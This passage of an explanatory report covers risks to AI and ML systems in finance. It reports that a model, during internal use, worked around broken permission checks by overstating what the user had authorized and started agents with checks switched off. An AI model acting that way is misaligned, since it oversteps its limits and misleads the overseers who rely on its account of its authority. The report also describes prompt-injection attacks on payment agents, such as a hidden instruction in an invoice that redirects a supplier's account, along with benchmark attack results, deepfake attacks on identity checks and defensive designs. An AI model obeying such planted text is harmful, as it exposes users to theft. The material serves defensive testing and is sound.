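The main attack studies do not measure G. Goldblum and colleagues put the average cost of their order-book attack at under $1, but that excludes fees, the trade the attacker makes to profit, and any legal penalty. Rizvani and colleagues measure the victim's loss, which averages $36,700 for the look-alike attack. The attacker does not receive that money, and trades from a $1 million portfolio are too small to move the prices of ten of the largest US companies by much. However, a rival or a political group may be willing to lose money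 to cause harm, so an attack that fails the profit test may still happen. In 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army sent a false tweet from the AP's account that cut the value of the S&P 500 by an estimated $136 billion within three minutes.

### When other traders react

Most of these studies use backtests, which replay past prices, and assume that the attack leaves the rest of the market unchanged. Yan and colleagues kept prices the same after the fake news. Goldblum and colleagues counted an attacker's order as filled as soon as anyone traded at that price, though real orders wait in a queue. Backtests could overstate or understate the damage, because in a real market other traders might exploit the fake orders, the company might deny the report within minutes, or more programs might join the selling.

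Testing language models on old news also gives them an unfair advantage, because they may have memorized what happened next, as Gemini had with the AP hoax. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* adds that most studies do not record the inputs behind each decision, so an auditor cannot confirm that the agent used only information available at the time.

A simulation with reacting traders can estimate how far the price would move. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, some traders buy whenever the price falls below the stock's true value of $100. Each AI agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, based on answers the team had collected from three language models. After a fake report of a regulatory investigation, agents based on the Chinese model DeepSeek caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. A seller who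 spread 120,000 shares over ten minutes, twice the number that 200 agents hold, lowered the price by only 2.6%, so the speed of the selling mattered more than the amount.

The result depends heavily on timing. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs. Crashing a more heavily traded stock would also take more agents. The simulated attacker posts the report but does not trade, so the results do not show what a short seller would earn after costs.

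### What position limits and trading pauses catch

Wang and Saxena then added safeguards to the market with 400 DeepSeek agents. The table gives the average largest fall in price after the fake report.

| Safeguard | Largest fall |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| Exchange trading pause | 8.2% |
| Position cap and loss limit | 3.6% |
| Automatic freeze on new orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% |
| Confirmation from a second source | 0.1% |

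The exchange pause is modelled on Limit Up-Limit Down, the US circuit breaker for individual stocks. It keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes, and halts trading if the price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds. The halt was never triggered in 300 runs with the fake report, because the agents sold over about four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

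The loss limit works by stopping the agent from trading. Replacing it with a stop-loss, which sells the shares once the loss reaches 3%, turned 400 of 450 simulated shocks into price falls of more than half, because each sale triggered others. Confirmation works only if the second source is independent. When the check failed for half of the agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

Wang and Saxena note that US brokers must already block orders above preset credit or capital limits. Such a limit might still let an agent spend $16,000 of its own $20,000 in response to a false report, so the firm also needs to cap the size of each order. Wang and Saxena examined the code of seven published trading agents and found that none enforces a position limit outside the language model.

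Limits and pauses also cannot catch missed trades. When look-alike letters in a headline hide good news about a company, the system may fail to buy, which breaks no limit and moves no price. A firm could detect this by counting the headlines its system fails to match to any company and checking a sample by hand.

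## Language-model agents that read untrusted text

A trading agent that sells because of a false news report has acted on bad information. In prompt injection, the text also contains an instruction to the model.

### Why a model may obey a document

Before a language model answers, software joins the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents into one sequence of text. The model predicts what should come next from the whole sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to obey the rules over the documents, but this training doesn't guarantee that they will. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) points out that models have no clear mechanism for telling instructions from data. A database, by contrast, can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels,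 so it never runs the name as a command.

Wording alone often doesn't determine whether a sentence is an instruction. "Pay within 30 days" describes a debt, but an owner who tells an agent to pay an invoice on its terms wants the agent to act on those words. Whether the agent should treat a sentence as an instruction depends on who wrote it and what authority they have, and neither may be clear from the text. Some developers have tried to build separate channels for instructions and data into the model. Alizadeh and colleagues cite one such method, StruQ, which cut the success rate of injections to under 2%.

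The possible harm depends on what the model is connected to. A chatbot that only answers questions reads little besides what its user types, so a user who tricks it mostly gets a bad answer. An assistant that retrieves documents also reads text by outsiders, who can distort other people's answers. The same text may cause an agent that can start payments to transfer money. According to Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, this may happen without the user typing anything.

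### An invoice on its way to payment

A fictional furniture shop uses an agent to pay its suppliers. When a timber merchant's invoice for $8,400 arrives by email, the shop has to trust something at every step.

| Step | What the shop trusts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Email arrives | The sender is the merchant | A thief controls the merchant's mailbox |
| Software extracts the text | The text matches the visible page | White text on a white background reaches the model |
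| Model reads the text | The model treats it as data | The model obeys a passage in it |
| Agent looks up the merchant's account | The record is correct | The agent changed the record after reading an earlier document |
| Agent calls the payment tool | The request reflects the owner's wishes | The bank sees a valid login and pays |
| Agent reports what it did | The report is complete | The report omits the change of account |

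Suppose a thief hides a message in the invoice, posing as the shop's owner and asking for the account number in the merchant's record to be changed. If the model makes the change, the rest of the software can work as designed and still send the thief $8,400. The shop could stop the theft without improving the model, for example by phoning the merchant on a known number before paying a new account.

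### The attack surface of an agent

The text an agent reads is the most obvious part of its attack surface. A realistic test puts malicious text only where an outsider could put it. The security firm Gray Swan followed this rule when it tested a model for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), using 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents. Gray Swan also required each place to have room for text of any length. A bank should drop the length requirement because it excludes the reference line of an incoming payment. That line is short, but any stranger can fill it in by sending one cent.

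An agent's memory matters because an instruction saved in its notes today may take effect next month, after someone has deleted the original email. The agent's tools determine what a successful attack can do, and they can be more dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that can read account records and send email can leak the records, which neither tool could do alone.

The last part is the authority the agent acts under. An agent that uses the shop owner's login can do anything the owner can. If the agent has its own login, the bank can restrict it to paying existing suppliers.

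### When the user is the attacker

In direct injection, the attacker is the person using the agent, such as an insurance customer who tells a claims agent that a supervisor has already approved the payout. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party and the victim is usually the user, as with the furniture shop.

Some controls work against only one of these. If a bank's agent can do only what the logged-in customer could do, a customer who tricks it into making a transfer gains nothing. That restriction does not protect the furniture shop, because its owner is allowed to send $8,400 to anyone. It also doesn't help when the agent makes a decision that customers cannot make for themselves, such as approving a claim.

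### Honest documents that confuse an agent

Suppose the timber merchant accidentally attaches its warehouse manual to an email. The manual tells staff to cancel duplicate orders, and the shop's agent cancels one of the shop's orders. This fits the literal definition of prompt injection because the model followed text in a document as an instruction, although nobody attacked the shop.

It seems better to reserve the term for text that someone wrote or placed to mislead the model, and to record the cancelled order as an ordinary error. Otherwise a bank would overestimate how often criminals target it. But the bank should still test documents that mislead the model by accident, because the loss is the same and the same controls can prevent it. As with false news, a fair test also needs genuine documents that the agent should act on, such as a notice that the amount owed has fallen.

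Fraud against an agent does not require prompt injection. If a forged invoice has the thief's account number printed in the usual place, the agent reads the invoice correctly and pays the thief. A model that never obeyed hidden instructions would still make this mistake.

### Tests on banking tasks

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, has a banking suite with 11 tools, 16 user tasks and nine attacks. The tasks are meant as a sample of realistic requests, not as a full test of a banking agent. Alizadeh and colleagues added four attacks that tell the agent to email the customer's personal data to an outsider. They tried them on six models that are now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4.

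Most of the models leaked data in around 20% of cases, and Llama 4 in 40%. The results depended heavily on what the attacker asked for. Requests for the password alone failed every time on five of the six models, so a tester who tried only that would have thought them safe. A request that left out the password succeeded 93% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The team then expanded the set to 48 tasks and tested GPT-4o, which leaked data in about 15% of cases. Payment tasks were less vulnerable than tasks that look up account details. This is weak reassurance for a bank whose agent makes payments, because the injections asked for data, and injections tend to work better when they resemble the user's task. An injection that asked for a transfer might succeed more often during a payment task.

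Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinVault*, tested direct injection and related tricks in 31 simulated financial workflows, such as loan approval and the review of cross-border transfers. The agent works with a database that it can change, so testers can check what it did as well as what it wrote. Financial compliance staff and security researchers identified 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations, then attacked each one in eight ways. The models were mostly from 2025. These are the results for six of the ten:

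| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses opened by at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted slightly more attacks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but more of its weaknesses were exploited by at least one attack. On this evidence, a bank should probably prefer Sonnet, because a fraudster who fails with one attack can try another.

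Insurance had the highest attack success rate for only three of the ten models, so the figures do not support Yang and colleagues' claim that it is the most vulnerable business line for most models. They also report that lending is safer because its rules are more explicit, but the "credit" group includes insurance claims, investment advice and money-laundering alerts, so its results do not support a conclusion about lending. Like most attack success rates, the benchmark's figures do not measure the size of each loss.

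*FinHarness* (2026), a later study of a defence for financial agents, used 107 of these attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini and ran each case once. The defence could help a current model much less, because GPT-4o-mini is old and small and leaves plenty of room for improvement.

### Newer models

Newer models do better in their developers' tests. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The two tests used different attacks, so the gap between these rates doesn't measure how much more dangerous indirect injection is. The chance of a real breach also depends on how often criminals try and what the agent can do.

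Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes Mythos as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. It also reports that the model accepts claims of authorization that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. A bank that looked only at the benchmark would miss this weakness, which a dishonest insurance customer might try to exploit by falsely claiming authority.

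Independent results vary more. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on software tasks in which they could run almost any command, with malicious text planted in files and program output. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% by model. An attack counted as successful only if the planted text affected what the agent did or decided, so quoting the text was not enough. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge and reasoning had only slightly lower attack success rates. The newest models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are also behind the best models of December 2026.

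These tests can't be combined into one ranking. Gray Swan, for instance, trained its automated attacker against Claude models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that this makes comparisons with other models uncertain. Zeng and colleagues add that attacks on agents are developing faster than peer review, and that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks. A bank therefore has to test its own agent, with the tools and permissions the agent will have when deployed. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that bank regulators in the United States and Europe are already scrutinizing agents.

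### Design measures and what they cost

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. Alizadeh and colleagues tested a simple version in which the model picks the tools it needs and cannot use the others. On the 16 original tasks, this cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 3.1%, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks. The method works well when the attack requires a tool that the task does not, such as an email tool when the task is to check a balance. It would do little for the furniture shop, whose agent needs the payment tool to pay the invoice. The shop would need a narrower tool that pays only accounts already on file.

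Another measure is to separate the part that reads from the part that acts. One model reads the invoice and fills in a form with fixed fields for the supplier, amount, due date and account number. A second program, which never sees the invoice, checks the form against the order and prepares the payment. A hidden instruction can still corrupt a field, but it can't make the second program do something new. This design is less flexible. If the merchant writes that the shop may deduct $300 for damaged planks, the form has no field for the deduction, so a person has to handle it. Alizadeh and colleagues note that nobody had systematically tested such designs against their data-leaking attacks.

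Payment limits and human approval should be part of the payment software, where no text the agent reads can change them. If a company pays 1,000 invoices a day and each takes three minutes to check, approving all of them would take 50 hours of work a day, which removes most of the reason for having an agent. If only 30 invoices involve a new account or an unusual amount, checking those takes an hour and a half. The approver also has to see the original document and the supplier's old account number, because an attacker may have manipulated the model that wrote the agent's summary.

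Good records make it possible to find and undo mistakes. They should include what the agent read, which tools it called and what each database entry contained before it was changed. The shop can then restore the merchant's old account number and find every payment that used the new one. Getting the money back is harder, particularly after an instant payment, and records cannot reverse a leak of personal data. Holding payments to new accounts for a day leaves time to cancel them, but it also delays payments to honest suppliers.

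Filters that look for malicious text can add protection, but they may also block many legitimate requests. In *FinVault*, the best of three filters detected 61% of attacks and wrongly flagged 30% of honest requests. Another flagged a larger share of honest requests (44%) than of attacks (37%). If one request in 1,000 were an attack, the best filter would wrongly flag about 300 honest requests for every attack attempted.

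An easier option is to add warnings to the model's instructions. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on especially vulnerable cases, and it reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. General-purpose safety filters left the rate at about 44%. The effect of the warnings on ordinary work varied by model. Google combines training, filters and limits on the surrounding system, which is sensible because each misses many attacks.

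### Do permissions matter more than the model?

Many people think limiting what an agent can do matters more than making its model harder to fool. Invented figures show why this is plausible for payments. Suppose thieves send a company 100 malicious invoices a year, the model follows the instructions in 4% of them, and each success costs the company $50,000. The expected annual loss is 4 × $50,000 = $200,000. A model that followed only 1% would reduce it to $50,000.

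Suppose the company keeps the first model but requires a person to approve any payment over $500 to a new account. If the approver misses one theft in ten, the expected loss from large payments is 4 × 0.1 × $50,000 = $20,000. Thieves who request $500 or less get at most 4 × $500 = $2,000, provided the company also limits the total it pays to new accounts. Otherwise, a thief could split $50,000 into 100 payments.

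Limits can also be verified, an advantage this calculation leaves out. A programmer can read the payment software's code and confirm that it blocks any transfer over $500, whatever the invoice contains. No comparable check can confirm that a model will refuse every malicious instruction.

But many financial decisions have no simple limit. An agent authorized to approve claims can approve a false one without exceeding its permissions. Fraudulent approvals make up 28% of the weaknesses in *FinVault*, and leaks of information another 12%. Fixed rules can prevent some of these failures, for example by rejecting a claim above the policy's maximum, but deciding whether a photograph of a damaged car is convincing requires judgment. Vulnerability also depends heavily on the choice of model, even when the permissions stay the same. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded 13 times as often against the most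 vulnerable model as against the least vulnerable one.

Permissions also help only if the agent can't get around them. Anthropic found rare cases during internal use in which Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it started other agents with the checks switched off. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. They are still a good reason to enforce limits in the bank's payment system, under a login the agent can't change.

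The claim is therefore convincing for payments, where software can check the amount and the account. It is much weaker for insurance claims, loan exceptions and money-laundering alerts, where the harmful action may be a decision the agent has to be able to make. None of the experiments described here varied both the model and its permissions, so the relative size of their effects in a real bank is unknown.

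### What zero successful attacks can prove

Suppose a bank makes 300 attempts to trick its agent and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, makes that chance 5%:

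(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The test shows that the rate is probably below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. At a rate of 1%, a criminal who sent 300 such invoices to agents like this one would succeed three times on average.

The bound applies only to attacks and tasks like those in the test. Alizadeh and colleagues found that repeating the user's request after every tool call stopped all attacks on the original 16 tasks. Four attacks per task made 64 attempts, which gives a bound of about 5%. The same defence was much less effective on the larger set of tasks. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

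Attempts are also rarely independent. If the 300 attempts consist of 30 scenarios with ten rewordings each, and the rewordings of a scenario nearly always succeed or fail together, the bank effectively has closer to 30 independent attempts, and the bound rises to almost 10%. The *FinVault* results show this kind of clustering. If the attacks had been independent, a 6.7% success rate would have meant that about 43% of Claude Haiku 4.5's weaknesses were exploited after eight tries each, but only 26% were.

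*AgentCanary* (2026), another set of tests for agents, emphasizes that a low success rate per attempt can still become a serious risk when attackers keep trying. At 3.77% per attempt, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) gives measured rates from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks on a desktop agent succeeded about 18% of the time with one attempt and nearly 80% of the time within 200. The same model withstood all 200 attempts when working as a coding agent, so a bank that had relied on the coding result would have badly underestimated the desktop agent's risk.

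To support a claim that fewer than one in 10,000 attacks succeeds, a bank would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success. It would have to repeat the test after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools that could affect how the agent responds.

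## Identity checks faced with forged faces and voices

Testers can follow published standards for the face checks that banks use to open accounts remotely, and independent laboratories offer the tests as a service. No other part of the attack surface has such an established testing system. A bank that tests an agent, for example, has to devise many of the attacks itself. However, the tests for face checks cover less than people may assume from a certificate.

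### Three checks in one

A remote KYC check runs three tests on the applicant's document and selfie. The first reads the document and looks for signs of forgery. The second converts the selfie and the document's photograph into lists of numbers, and reports a match if the lists are similar enough. The third, called a liveness check, tests whether the selfie shows a live person. Active liveness checks require the applicant to do something, such as turn their head, while passive ones analyse the picture without any extra step.

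Staff may also review the result. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a draft from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, lists arrangements ranging from no human involvement, to review of low-scoring cases only, to a live video call.

The face checks depend on the document check. They can show that a living applicant resembles the photograph, but if the document is forged, that resemblance does not prove who the applicant is.

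Some banks also recognise callers by their voices. The ISO draft covers synthetic voices and rates both voice recordings and photographs of faces as easy for an attacker to obtain. The main public tests cover only faces and documents, so a bank cannot use their results to judge a voice check.

### Fakes in front of the camera and behind it

In a presentation attack, a fraudster shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. In an injection attack, the fraudster replaces the camera's data with another image or video before the software analyses it. Either attack can use a deepfake, an AI-made forgery of a person's face or voice.

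A liveness check may detect paper, screens and masks solely from the traces they leave in a picture. An injected video may not contain these traces, so the software also needs other evidence, such as signs that the video did not come from the phone's camera, flaws in the forged face, or a failure to follow randomly chosen instructions. Good results against printed photographs therefore do not show how well a system detects injected video.

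Injection may also be the larger threat, because a criminal who has found a way in can repeat the attack many times, according to experts in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. They add that camera makers could build in cryptographic proof of a video's origin, but are unlikely to be required to soon.

### Two error rates and one threshold

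The established standard for presentation attacks is ISO/IEC 30107-3, part of ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). One of its two main measures, the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), is the share of attacks that a system accepts as genuine. The other, the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), is the share of genuine people it rejects as fakes.

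Suppose a laboratory tries 200 attacks and 1,000 genuine selfies on a system that scores each from 0 to 100 and accepts anything above a threshold.

| Threshold | Attacks accepted | APCER | Genuine people refused | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 of 200 | 5% | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| 80 | 2 of 200 | 1% | 60 of 1,000 | 6% |

A bank with 100,000 applicants a year, 500 of them using fakes, would accept 25 fakes at the lower threshold and five at the higher one. But at the higher threshold it would refuse 5,970 genuine applicants instead of 995, or about 249 more for each extra fake it stopped. If each wrong refusal costs $40, the higher threshold saves money only when a fake account costs the bank more than about $10,000.

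A vendor that quotes only one of the two rates can make almost any system look good. Buyers should also be careful with claims of "Level 2" compliance because, as VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* explains, the standard has no levels. The levels belong to a test programme run by the laboratory iBeta.

### How laboratories test injected video

CEN, a European standards body, published the first specification for injection tests, CEN/TS 18099 *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in November 2024. The provisional specification is initially valid for three years, and after two years CEN asks its members whether to turn it into a full European standard.

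*Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) outlines the method, in which the tester looks for an attack that gets through, tries to repeat it, and then rates how difficult it was. Carta edited the specification and runs a laboratory that sells such tests. Under the ISO draft, which builds on the European specification, testers award points for seven factors, including time, expertise, equipment and access to the victim's biometric data. They score each factor once for discovering the attack and once for repeating it. A total of 30 to 39 points makes an attack "substantial", and 40 or more makes it "high".

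The number of tests depends on the level the vendor wants. For the substantial level, the laboratory must use at least ten kinds of fake and two ways of injecting them, and spend 25 person-days on the tests. For the high level, it must use at least 15 kinds and three ways, and spend at least 30 days. At both levels, the tests must include attacks that the product's own list of threats does not mention. At the basic level, developers may assess themselves.

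A product fails if the tester can repeat an attack rated at or below the chosen level. If only a harder attack succeeds, the product passes and the laboratory records that attack as a residual risk. The result is a pass or a fail, with no equivalent of APCER.

The laboratory also runs at least 300 genuine transactions, and the draft recommends that the product refuse no more than 15% of them. That is a generous limit, three times the 5% that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) allowed in its 2025 liveness tests. A sample of 300 also gives only a rough estimate, because a product that refused 45 (15%) could have a true refusal rate of anywhere from about 11% to 19%.

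The ISO standard is unfinished. Comments on the first draft closed in June 2025, and in July 2026 the European specification was still the only one in use, according to Biometric Update. In a sponsored article, Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), iBeta says it expects ISO to publish the standard in 2027. Early in 2026, Allgrove, a testing specialist, expected the standard to need almost two more years to mature, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*. ISO/IEC's separate project on testing deepfake detectors, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, is at an earlier stage.

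European rules are moving faster than the ISO standard. Qualified trust service providers, which issue electronic signatures and certificates under EU law, must complete tests of presentation attacks, injection attacks and face matching by the end of 2026, as Singal (2026) reports in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*. More laboratories are becoming qualified to run these tests, according to Mayhew (2026) in *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge*. But only a small group of vendors still had confirmed compliance in October, according to Burt (2026) in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*.

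### Results from independent tests

*Seeing is Living?* (2022) was already questioning whether liveness checks were secure against deepfakes. The best public evidence now comes from DHS, which tests commercial products at a facility in Maryland. In an earlier round, the median error rate on screens and printouts was 2%, but one liveness system's was 88%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Four systems stopped every attack.

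DHS tested 18 liveness systems in its 2025 round. Of the 12 passive systems, eight met its limit for refusing genuine users, but only one met its limit for accepting attacks. Of the six active systems, two met the limit for refusals and three met the limit for attacks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives figures for three of the strongest systems. DHS keeps the vendors anonymous, but their announcements show which results are theirs.

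| System | Type | Attacks accepted | Genuine users refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | About 6% |

The headline of Identy.io's announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), omits the last figure, which is above the DHS limit. One success among 12 passive systems is thin support for the view of Paravision's product chief, who sees the company's result as a sign that passive checks are no longer weaker than active ones. DHS also tested the two types differently, using live volunteers for the active systems and images collected beforehand for the passive ones. Biometric Update does not give the number of attacks behind these percentages, so small differences between systems may be due to chance.

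Face matching did better. DHS tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, and five systems met all its goals, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Paravision reported 26 false matches in nearly eight million comparisons of different people, or about one in 300,000. DHS probably reached that total by comparing each volunteer's selfies from three phones with everyone else's documents, since 1,632 × 1,631 × 3 is just under eight million. Each face therefore appears in thousands of comparisons, so this rate is less certain than the number of comparisons suggests.

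Document checks did worst. Only two of the seven systems accepted few enough forgeries to meet the DHS limit, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The system that refused the fewest genuine documents (0.6%) accepted 13.8% of forged ones. Another refused more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of forged ones.

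According to the ISO draft, the French, German, Spanish and EU cybersecurity agencies have all identified injection attacks as feasible. In July 2026, an official of the US Government Accountability Office told Congress that the agency responsible for a government identity-verification service needed to address fraud threats (Cruz Cain (2026), in *Identity Verification*). These warnings do not show how often such attacks succeed against banks, and neither do vendors' growth figures. For example, Carta quotes iProov's figure of a 783% rise in injection attacks during 2024, but the rise could have started from a very small number, and the figure includes failed attempts.

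### What a certificate leaves out

New forgery tools can make a certificate out of date. Suppose an attack scores 41 points, nine of them because it requires an expert. A product beaten only by this attack passes at the substantial level. If new software lets someone with moderate skill carry out the attack, expertise counts for four points, the total drops to 36, and the same product would fail. A specialist at iBeta considers this kind of scoring "a little bit future proof" because ratings can change with technology. New ratings can improve later tests, but they do not update a certificate that a bank already relies on.

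Each certificate also covers only part of the process. ISO/IEC 30107-3 excludes attacks behind the camera and the security of the system as a whole, and the European specification excludes presentation attacks, so a bank needs both results. For example, Burt reports that Idemia's injection detection blocked every attack in a laboratory assessment, but that its liveness system accepted 3.3% of presentation attacks in the DHS test. Neither certificate covers the document check, where the DHS results were weakest.

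Errors add up across the steps of an identity check. If the document check rejects 5% of genuine applicants, the liveness check 5% and the face match 1%, and these errors are independent, nearly 11% of genuine applicants fail at least one step. The bank then needs another way to admit them, such as a call with staff, and criminals can try to deceive the staff too. In the Hong Kong deepfake fraud that cost a company $25 million, the criminals fooled an employee on a video call, so a liveness certificate would have made no difference.

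Average error rates can also hide large differences between groups. In the DHS matching test, the median system wrongly matched people with similar demographic characteristics about 11 times as often as randomly chosen people. The higher rate matters more to a bank, because a criminal may use the document of someone who looks similar. Paravision, which sells a passive system, says DHS also found higher error rates among older users in some active systems. A laboratory that tested only 30 older people and refused none could not rule out a true refusal rate of nearly 10%. In its earlier round, DHS also found significant differences between phone models.

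### What tests of credit, fraud and agents could borrow

Fixed classes of attack suit face checks because faces and phone cameras are much the same at every bank. A credit model's feasible set depends on the lender's application form and on which answers the lender verifies, so a common list of attacks would fit few lenders well. Agents differ in their tools, and new attacks on them appear quickly. But testers of face checks, credit models and agents could all adopt the rule that some attacks must come from outside the product's own list of threats.

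Rating attacks by effort could be more useful still. A bank could require that no attack below a certain score succeed against its fraud model or agent, which would express the attack budget in days, skills and equipment. But under the ISO draft, an attack can receive up to 43 points for discovery alone, enough for the "high" rating even if repeating it takes no effort. A criminal group could discover an attack once and reuse it on thousands of payments, so the bank should score repetition separately and consider how much money each success yields.

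Independent laboratory testing works best for products that many banks buy in the same form, such as a vendor's fraud score or a ready-made agent. To test a bank's own credit model, the laboratory would have to recreate the bank's data, cut-offs and manual checks. Even for face checks, the ISO draft lets the developer keep the laboratory's report private, so a bank should insist on seeing it before buying the product.

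Reporting both error rates against limits set in advance is the easiest feature to copy. For an agent, the two rates could be the share of attacks that succeed and the share of legitimate tasks that the agent refuses or gets wrong. Error rates are harder to measure in credit, because a lender learns late whether a borrower repays and never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid, whereas a laboratory knows whether a living person was in front of the camera. Published results should also name vendors. DHS keeps them anonymous, so a bank can see how much products vary but can identify only those whose makers come forward, and vendors with poor results have little reason to do so.

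## Failure without an attacker: changed conditions, feedback and shared models

Drift can make a model fail even if nobody attacks it. It can occur in the inputs, the outcomes, or the relationship between them.

### Three kinds of drift

In lending, input drift is a change in who applies for loans. Suppose 80% of a lender's customers are employees, 2% of whom default, and 20% are freelancers, 10% of whom default. The overall default rate is 3.6%. If the lender advertises to freelancers until they make up half of its customers, the overall rate rises to 6%. A model that predicts 2% for employees and 10% for freelancers is still accurate, because the default rate within each group has not changed.

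Drift in the link, which researchers call concept drift, is a change in how likely a given kind of borrower is to default. Suppose the lender's mix of customers stays the same, but a new tax raises the default rate among freelancers from 10% to 22%. The overall rate is again 6%, but the model now predicts less than half of the freelancers' true risk. The lender cannot tell from the overall rate which of these changes has happened, so it needs separate default rates for each group or score band.

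Outcome drift is a change in the default rate while defaulters and repayers each look much as they did before. A mild recession might cause this. The model still ranks borrowers equally well, so its AUC stays the same, but its predicted probabilities of default are too low. The lender can often correct them by rescaling, without training a new model.

### The population stability index

Because defaults take months to appear, a lender usually monitors inputs and scores first. The population stability index (PSI) measures how far their distribution has moved. The lender sorts applicants into bins and compares each bin's share now, a, with its share when the lender built the model, e:

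PSI = the sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

| Score band | Share at launch | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.80) = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 35% | 0.05 × ln(1.17) = 0.008 |
| High | 20% | 25% | 0.05 × ln(1.25) = 0.011 |

The total is about 0.04. By custom, lenders ignore values below 0.1, look into values between 0.1 and 0.25, and treat anything higher as a major change. These levels are rules of thumb from credit scoring. They do not come from a statistical test or from lenders' measured losses at each level.

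The customary levels also ignore sample size. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) shows that when nothing has changed, the index averages about (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m) for B bins and samples of n and m applicants. A lender that compares 100 new applicants with 10,000 old ones in ten bins should expect about 0.09 by chance alone, and the index will exceed 0.1 roughly a third of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each sample and three bins, chance produces a value above 0.012 only 5% of the time. The 0.04 in the table would then almost certainly reflect a real change, although a lender following the customary levels would ignore it.

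A model can still be accurate when the index is large. When freelancers grow from 20% to 50% of customers, the index for employment type is 0.42, well into the alarm range, yet the model's predictions are still correct. When the tax doubles freelancers' defaults, the predictions are wrong but the index is zero. A lender that relied on the index would therefore rebuild the model unnecessarily in the first case and miss the failure in the second.

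### Drift that looks like an attack

If stated incomes rise by 8% in three months, wages may have gone up, or brokers may be coaching applicants to exaggerate. The index is the same in both cases. Zeng and colleagues warn that slow poisoning may cause no immediate anomaly, so it can also pass for ordinary drift. To find the cause, the lender needs evidence from sources other than the applicants.

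| Evidence | Real pay rises | Coached applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll or tax records | Rise by about as much as stated incomes | Stay flat |
| Stated incomes near the lender's cut-off | No unusual jump | Pile up just above it |
| Source of the rise | Most brokers and regions | A few brokers or websites |
| Later repayments | About as good as predicted | Worse than predicted |

None of this is conclusive alone. A pay deal at one large employer can produce a cluster of higher incomes in one town, and honest applicants often round their income up to the number a lender has chosen as its cut-off. Poor repayments may mean only that a recession has begun. Payroll records are the best evidence because coaching does not change them. The lender can check them for a random sample of a few hundred applicants within days.

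### The pandemic

US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% in April. Job losses had led to more missed payments in earlier recessions, so banks prepared for the same. According to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the banks it insures set aside $61.9 billion for bad loans in the second quarter of 2020.

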